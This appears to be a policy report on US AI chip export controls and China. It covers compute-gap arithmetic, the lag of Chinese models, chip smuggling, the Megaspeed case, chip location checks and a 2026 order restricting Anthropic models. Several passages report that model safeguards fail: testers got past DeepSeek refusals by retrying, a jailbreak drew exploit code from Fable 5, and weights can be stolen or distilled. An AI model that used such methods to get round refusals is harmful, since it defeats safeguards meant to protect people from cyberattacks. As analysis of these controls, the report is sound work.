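By 2030 China's own chip output matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement combined with fast Chinese expansion leads to a fivefold gap, and so does a transactional policy combined with slow expansion. Jensen Huang argues that denying chips speeds up Chinese production and selling them holds it back, which would bring about these two combinations. If he is right, strict enforcement produces a twelvefold gap in 2027, but by 2030 the gap is only fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy. If Beijing will support its chipmakers equally in either case, as Bresnick argues, the policies should be compared at the same rate of Chinese expansion, and strict enforcement leaves a larger gap at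 both rates. The controls on chipmaking equipment matter a great deal because they help determine how fast China can expand.

Rhodium considers a muddle between the two scenarios most likely, with the White House unwilling to commit itself and Beijing continuing to pursue self-reliance.

The gap could plausibly double within about a year because Chinese companies seem to rent most of the compute they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the compute China owns in 2026 is less than 5 per cent of the American total. A sixfold gap means Chinese firms can use about 17 per cent of that total. If both estimates are roughly right, more than two-thirds of the compute Chinese firms can use comes from chips they do not own. The true share is uncertain because the studies may count compute differently and cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

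Licensed sales could also have added greatly to China's chip supply. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and equivalents, almost exactly Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for the year in H100-equivalents. If Beijing had let them all in, they would have about doubled the supply available from Huawei alone. IFP, a Washington think tank, had warned before Trump's decision that the H200 would outperform anything Chinese companies could make and arrive in much larger numbers. The H200 does outperform Chinese chips, but it has not so far arrived in those numbers because Beijing blocked most of the imports.

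### Turning a ratio into months

A compute gap of 6 does not reveal how far behind China is in time. To estimate that, suppose American compute grows by a factor *g* every year and China has 1/*R* as much. China's total today then equals the American total of *L* years ago, when g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

McGuire estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If this growth factor, *g*, is rounded to 4, doubling the compute gap adds ln(2)/ln(4), or half a year, to China's lag.

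If better algorithms also make each chip six times as effective every year, and developers in both countries learn of them at once, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. Doubling the gap then adds ln(2)/ln(24) = 0.22 years, or about 2.6 months, to the delay. The delay is shorter because a Chinese developer with only as many chips as an American laboratory had a year ago can still use this year's algorithms.

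If both countries have the same algorithms, a threefold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about four months, a sixfold gap to about seven, and a 17-fold gap to almost eleven. On compute alone, the lags are 10, 16 and 25 months. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 has American models 12 to 24 months ahead. If algorithms spread freely, even the 17-fold gap, Rhodium's widest, would leave China just under 12 months behind. If each new method reached China six months late, the lag would grow by another 3.4 months, enough to reach the lower end of Anthropic's range. This is one reason Anthropic wants secrecy and action against distillation as well as chip controls.

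The formula omits several things that could change the answer a good deal:

- National totals are not what a laboratory trains with. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory has only 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would give a lag of less than five months with shared algorithms. On the other hand, Lin Junyang said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, so the gap in research compute may be wider than the gap in total compute.
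- Developers can copy finished models as well as methods. Distillation lets a laboratory skip some of the experiments that its rival had to pay for.
- AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead grow, as Parrack's own calculation shows.
- A model's quality is not the only thing compute buys. If two countries had identical models but one had twelve times the compute, it could run about twelve times as many copies, whether as programmers or as hackers.

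The growth rates are also uncertain. If progress is faster, a given ratio amounts to fewer months, but capability advances more in each month.

### How far Chinese models trail

To measure a lag, researchers first need one scale for models that have taken different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), treats models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each problem *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

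p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer calculates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's current ability.

CAISI used 16 sets of problems and 35 models and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, the model looked only about two months behind. The results differ mainly because the tests used different kinds of problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics, scoring 97 per cent on one test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Private tests are usually better evidence because developers cannot tune a model to problems they have never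 seen. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result.

Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), used two indexes to estimate how far it trailed the best US models. On Epoch's index, which uses a statistical method like CAISI's, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to office tasks and short programming jobs, it was less than two months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the same month that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

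| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
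| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |

A model can be near the frontier in one field and far from it in another. Kimi K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). In a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). People worried about market share and people worried about attacks on power grids could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results.

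Some headlines give the gap in test scores rather than the lag in time. Caixin Global (2026), for example, reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. A small gap in scores can take a long time to close if progress on that test is slow.

These comparisons also use released models, but Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026, and outside partners got it only in April. scaling01 therefore also asked how long Chinese laboratories would take to reach that model's level, and extrapolated to March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That is about twice the lag that the same blogger found by looking backward, partly because Mythos Preview was a large advance. Chinese laboratories may catch up sooner than this forecast. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that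 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October, though that index has overstated Chinese models' abilities before.

The lag may soon grow. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, but it expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average, and with yearly releases it would be six months old. Yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before.

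This is near the 2.6 months that the formula gives for a doubled gap, but the sources were describing a complete cutoff, which the November rule does not impose. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

### DeepSeek and the argument from scarcity

Many critics of the controls think that a shortage of chips has made Chinese engineers better. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that the controls bought time but also pushed Chinese companies to make their progress in AI less dependent on the quantity of hardware. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, cites DeepSeek as a sign that technical adaptation can offset having fewer chips.

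The case for doubting the controls rests largely on DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which came out in December 2024 and used several new techniques that made it much cheaper to train and run. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's success encouraged people who doubted a central assumption of the controls, that a frontier developer needs huge numbers of the best chips.

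DeepSeek did real engineering, and a shortage of chips gave it a good reason to. But V3 is a poor test of strict controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. American developers had no such shortage of chips, yet Amodei pointed out that they were already cutting their costs at a similar rate.

Efficiency offsets a compute gap only for as long as the other side lacks it. If Chinese developers had methods that made their chips go *E* times as far as American ones, the formula would become

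L = (ln R − ln E) / ln(24)

Closing a sixfold gap would take methods six times as efficient, which at the assumed rate of progress means staying a year ahead in algorithms. DeepSeek published its main techniques, so any laboratory could adopt them and apply them to more chips, which brings *E* back towards 1.

The later experience of DeepSeek and Moonshot also suggests that ingenuity has not removed the need for more chips. McGuire notes that in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2, DeepSeek called access to compute its biggest constraint. CAISI found the company's next major model eight months behind. In July 2026, Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a much larger successor to Kimi K3 (Chen 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

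The scarcity argument is more convincing over a longer period. According to Epoch, Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix, and they show Huawei what future models will need. Nvidia gained much of its advantage by working with demanding customers in this way. The effect is small so far because Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them, but stricter controls would make those chips harder to get.

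### Separating the controls from other causes

A seven-month lag would not prove that the controls caused it. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so it cannot show whether China was catching up faster before then. American laboratories also had a head start, richer investors and many of the researchers who invented the methods.

Nvidia's past sales give a crude estimate of how much the controls have added to China's lag. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had kept buying that share of its chips, the rest of the world would have had three to four times as many as China. The American advantage is now about sixfold, so the controls may have multiplied the gap by 1.5 to 2. By the formula, this adds about 1.5 to 2.6 months of lag with shared algorithms, or 3.5 to 6 months from compute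 alone.

That estimate could easily be too low or too high. At the time, Nvidia sold many chips for video games, and it is uncertain how much Chinese companies would have spent in the AI boom. American cloud companies now invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. McGuire attributes the difference mainly to the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy, but they may also have less money to spend.

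Compute is not the only thing that determines a model's quality. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Google's models were behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, although Google designs its own AI chips and no export control limits its supply. Europe can also buy American chips, but its models trail China's. Unlimited access to chips would therefore not have guaranteed Chinese laboratories a place at the frontier.

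Comparing chip prices across countries would give a better test. If the controls cause the shortage, the same server should cost much more in mainland China than in a country without restrictions, while a worldwide shortage would raise prices everywhere. The threefold rise in Chinese H200 server prices by October 2026 suggests that compute is scarce, but without prices from elsewhere it does not show how much of the scarcity comes from American policy.

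The remote-access rule is also close to a natural experiment, because it affects some Chinese laboratories much more than others. But American companies have made distillation harder at the same time, so the rule's effect is difficult to isolate. The Business Times reported that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of those safeguards against distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the delay before then, though one source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

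Better safeguards would slow every laboratory that relies on distillation, wherever its chips are, while the rule should mainly slow those that rent large clusters abroad. If Moonshot releases models less often during 2027 while laboratories with enough chips inside China keep their pace, the rule is the more likely cause.

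## Whether chips can be tracked and smuggling stopped

Chip controls hold back Chinese developers only if the chips stay at their declared destinations. The proposal to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states also needs a record of who holds each chip, which American law does not yet require. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

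### How researchers estimate smuggling

No customs office counts smuggled chips, so Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left the legal supply chain. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Some may be false, some shipments may never have reached China, and many cases never come to light. If *A* is the alleged total, *r* the share that really arrived, and *d* the share of all smuggling that somebody discovers, the true total is

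S = A × r / d

Epoch's central value for *d* is 25 per cent, based partly on how much tax evasion the authorities detect. With *r* set at one half for illustration, this gives a total of 564,000 H100-equivalents, close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation. The total rises to 1.4 million if 10 per cent of smuggling is detected and falls to 176,000 if 80 per cent is detected. Nobody can measure *d* directly, so learning more about the known cases would not narrow this range much.

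Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case concerns the Singapore company Megaspeed. The evidence there is weaker, and Epoch allows that none of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China.

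At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 by the 204 to 12,000 chips it estimated each one sells a year, which gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the estimates from both ends, Epoch settles on 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 falls within that range, but the two are not independent because both drew on work by the Center for a New American Security.

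*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so the figure corresponds to between 1.1 and 2.1 million H100s, depending on whether it includes the server and cooling. That overlaps the top of Epoch's range, and SemiAnalysis could also count chips that arrived during most of 2026.

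The 1.5 gigawatts comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check most of it. Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) published some of the trade data behind it. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most countries' trade figures disagree somewhat, and the main reason here is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The mismatch therefore shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which can be legal.

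SemiAnalysis argues from their price that many of these servers are AI servers. Those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. It puts the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would draw about 0.4 gigawatts, so the public data for 2026 support only about a quarter of the total. The rest depends on earlier years and private sources.

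A server sold at a high price is also not necessarily illegal. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China after Washington allowed their sale. At the same $400,000 per server, these would account for about $2 billion. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States itself, and new licence requirements for Southeast Asia would not stop chips re-exported from the United States.

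Investigators can rarely follow individual chips through documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These cases confirm that the trade exists but are little help in estimating its size, because they amount to a tiny fraction of what Epoch and SemiAnalysis infer.

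### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal at the time. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which made it the largest buyer in the region.

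US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000, but when Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found only about 86,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

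A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official account. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

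Press reports allege that Nvidia tried to intervene. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects these accounts, most of which come from unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told the investigators by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to contact them. The investigators declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its inquiry, reportedly at the Justice Department's request. The order of events does not show that Nvidia's lawyer caused the pause, since regulators often step back during a criminal investigation to avoid interfering with it.

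The delay in restricting Megaspeed is better documented. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Only the Commerce Department could add it. Asked about Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, President Trump said he "might have delayed it". Bessent and Lutnick are rivals for control of export policy, so each has reason to blame the other. But the dates support part of Bessent's complaint, because BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after inspecting it.

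The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent, four affiliates and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had financial dealings with one of them. All seven now need a licence for any item under US export law, with a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say diversion occurred.

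Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that a restricted Nvidia rack, which holds 72 Blackwell-generation chips, was in a data centre near Shanghai linked to Alice Huang. The reporters traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The company that had pledged it as security for a loan described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The rack's presence shows that Nvidia's most tightly controlled products reach China, but it does not show that Megaspeed sent the rack there.

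BIS had noticed Megaspeed by 2024, so detection was not the main weakness in this case. Nvidia stopped supplying the company long before the government restricted it. Singapore's officials also describe poor cooperation, saying they asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

### What BIS can afford to check

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. The bureau has roughly 600 employees, who handle licences and enforcement for every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. For years it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed's purchases alone were worth almost twenty times the bureau's annual budget.

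Prosecutors have been more active recently. Under the second Trump administration, they have charged 17 people in six investigations over smuggling allegedly worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice. But cases are slow, and the chips may have been in use for a year or more by the time a case reaches court.

Some checks take little effort. In the Supermicro case, the Bangkok company OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the customer's electricity supply would have had good reason to ask questions before shipping.

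Inspections can also be cheap if BIS has a list of serial numbers. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one is missing is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In Nvidia's first audit, about 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips were missing. Asking to see ten chips chosen at random would have revealed a shortfall with 99 per cent probability. Even if only 1 per cent were missing, asking to see 300 would reveal it 95 per cent of the time. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how often random testing would catch compromised chips at the factory.

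An inspector who finds chips missing has the harder task of checking the owner's explanation. The owner may say the chips are in another warehouse, as Nvidia eventually said of Megaspeed's, and the inspector must visit that warehouse before anyone can move chips into it. A good inspection system therefore needs enough inspectors to visit several sites at once, and host governments that will let them in.

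### Customer checks and the first weeks of the remote-access rule

Counting chips does not reveal who is using them. Under the November 2026 rule, data centre operators and their suppliers must find out how much computing power a customer rents and whether it has a Chinese parent company. Banks already make similar checks on their customers to prevent money laundering.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades such checks for technical readiness. For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They could add up the hours and flag any customer nearing a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise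 their work.

The main gap is that each provider sees only its own records, so a customer refused by one can divide its work among several others. Banks report suspicious transactions to a national agency, which can link reports from different banks. Malaysia and Thailand have no equivalent agency to combine data centres' records of computing power, and BIS would need those governments' help to set one up.

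The remote-access rule changed the market within days of taking effect. According to reports gathered by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are holding back existing orders from those countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and lenders have paused financing for such data centres.

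These reactions go further than the rule, which requires licences but does not ban sales. Suppliers may be cautious because they don't know what BIS will approve, and some shipments may resume once it begins issuing licences. Until then, customers with no connection to China also have to wait. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence of diversion, which makes it harder for these governments to judge whether the burden is fair.

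The sales could also increase smuggling. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenants owns expensive chips that lose value every month, and the best offers may come from dealers who supply China. SemiAnalysis had argued before the rule that remote access had advantages for Washington, which could monitor what Chinese laboratories did on rented chips and cut them off almost instantly. Washington can do neither with smuggled chips. Epoch's history of the trade supports the concern about smuggling, since smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The remote-access rule will reduce China's computing power by much less if laboratories replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

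### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can help prove its location. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the time it took to reply limits how far it can be from the landmark.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip within a distance of

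d = 200 × t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It will usually be much closer, because cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious inspector would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres to allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose a company registers a chip in southern Malaysia, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shanghai, or it may be in Malaysia on a slow connection.

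The test would clear most honest owners and leave inspectors with a short list of chips that responded slowly or not at all. Some of these would have innocent explanations, because owners switch chips off and some companies keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security. The government would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must show it to an inspector.

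Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to rule out a chip in China, a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, which only chips in or near the city could manage. Hong Kong borders the mainland, so timing could hardly distinguish the two. The test also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because a thief who extracted the key could answer from anywhere. A chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

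Location verification needs little new hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software to estimate which country a chip is in, starting with its Blackwell generation, and that customers could choose whether to install it. Smugglers would not do so voluntarily, so the software helps enforcement only if the law or the sales contract requires customers to install it.

### Stronger controls inside the chip

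Some researchers want chips that can enforce rules as well as report their location. Ansari grades such features by readiness: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), needing research and development, or speculative. Ansari rates metering, in which a chip counts its own calculations, as needing research and development. The table applies the same scale to other features, based on what companies and researchers have already built.

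| Feature | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is near a known place | Near-term |
| Fixed networking limit | Slows data exchange with all other chips | Deployable now; Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 this way |
| Selective networking limit | Allows fast exchange only within an approved group, so that buyers cannot build larger clusters | Needs research and development |
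| Remote authorisation | Stops the chip unless it regularly receives a new digital licence | Needs research and development |
| Tamper-evident seals | Show an inspector that someone has opened the device | Deployable now against ordinary owners |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Disables the chip if someone tries to open it | Needs research and development to withstand a state |

Remote authorisation would be the most powerful of these, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which could block essential functions. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. The chip has room for them, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to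 develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If development started now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the years that Dario Amodei expects to be decisive.

The other methods are only as reliable as the chip's tamper resistance, because whoever owns a chip can tamper with it in a laboratory. Existing commercial protections would probably not stop a government. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, which would be enough if inspectors return regularly. This works in a Malaysian data centre that admits inspectors, but not for a chip that has already reached China.

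Nvidia opposes anything that would let an outsider disable its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile states could discover a hidden switch and use it themselves. This is a serious objection to remote authorisation, since a flaw could disable chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. It is a much weaker objection to location verification, which only requires the chip to respond to a query and gives nobody the power to turn it off. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, because customers may prefer a rival's chips without controls.

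Foreign buyers worry that Washington could use the switch on purpose. A government that builds its public services on American chips would have to trust every future American president not to cut it off in a dispute. Beijing has already summoned Nvidia over a proposal to track the company's chips. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards, so these fears are not far-fetched.

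One proposal is for rival blocs each to supply a security processor for the same chip, which would run only if both agreed. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. The United States would have to let its rival help design the controls, so the scheme would suit an agreement between governments much better than a smuggling law.

### The Chip Security Act

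The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Sellers would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

According to Faisal, the version negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill in early December 2026 is more flexible, because it would let companies either locate their chips or check inventories. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed it.

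Allowing both methods makes technical sense. Timing works continuously and needs no visit, so it suits a data centre in southern Malaysia, while an inventory suits a site in Hanoi or one that keeps its chips offline. The choice becomes a weakness if companies can pick whichever method is easier to satisfy and check their own inventories. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed produced two very different results within a year, and the number of chips it found the second time is still not public. BIS would therefore need its own inspectors to verify some of the counts and visit chips that stop responding.

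## Whether advanced models can be kept from spreading

Even if a government could track every AI chip, it would not control the models people train on them. Training a frontier model can take a hundred thousand chips running for a month, but it produces a file that can be copied. Someone who obtains the file, or collects enough of the model's answers, can skip much of that work. In June 2026 the US government tried to control models directly by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

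### How a capability leaves the laboratory

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can strip out its safeguards. Because the file is large, a laboratory can gain time to notice a theft by capping the speed at which data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about 19 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second but 13 days at 10 megabits a second. The laboratory can also keep fewer copies and give fewer employees access to them, though Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that any such measures would stop a superpower.

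Publishing the weights spreads a model just as completely. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect after publication, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A government can prevent this kind of spread only before publication, and only where developers obey its laws.

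Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, but they may still get dangerous help from it. They can lie about who they are, buy access from a reseller, or "jailbreak" the model by wording requests so that its safeguards fail. Companies respond with identity checks, monitoring and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious exchanges. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still yields nothing dangerous.

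Distillation also starts with an account, but the customer wants the answers as training material for a rival model.

### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to find and repair software flaws.

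Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, in any country, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

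The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

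The letter did not describe the threat. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. If it is right, though, attackers could get the capabilities described in the Amazon report elsewhere, despite the order.

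Officials may have had another reason for banning access. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That fear would better explain the ban, since fixing one jailbreak would not have removed the danger.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. For a few days, American organisations that run critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, while the public could not use the version with more safeguards. This made sense if officials trusted known users more than classifiers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

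Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide computing power for testing them. Mythos 5 went back to approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The order led to tighter safeguards and closer government testing, but also to an 18-day shutdown.

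It remains unclear whether Washington has the legal power to do this. Under export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a person using Fable 5 sees only its answers. The government could argue that a rival who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access amounts to release. The essay counters that giving a foreigner in the United States ordinary software in the form that computers run does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

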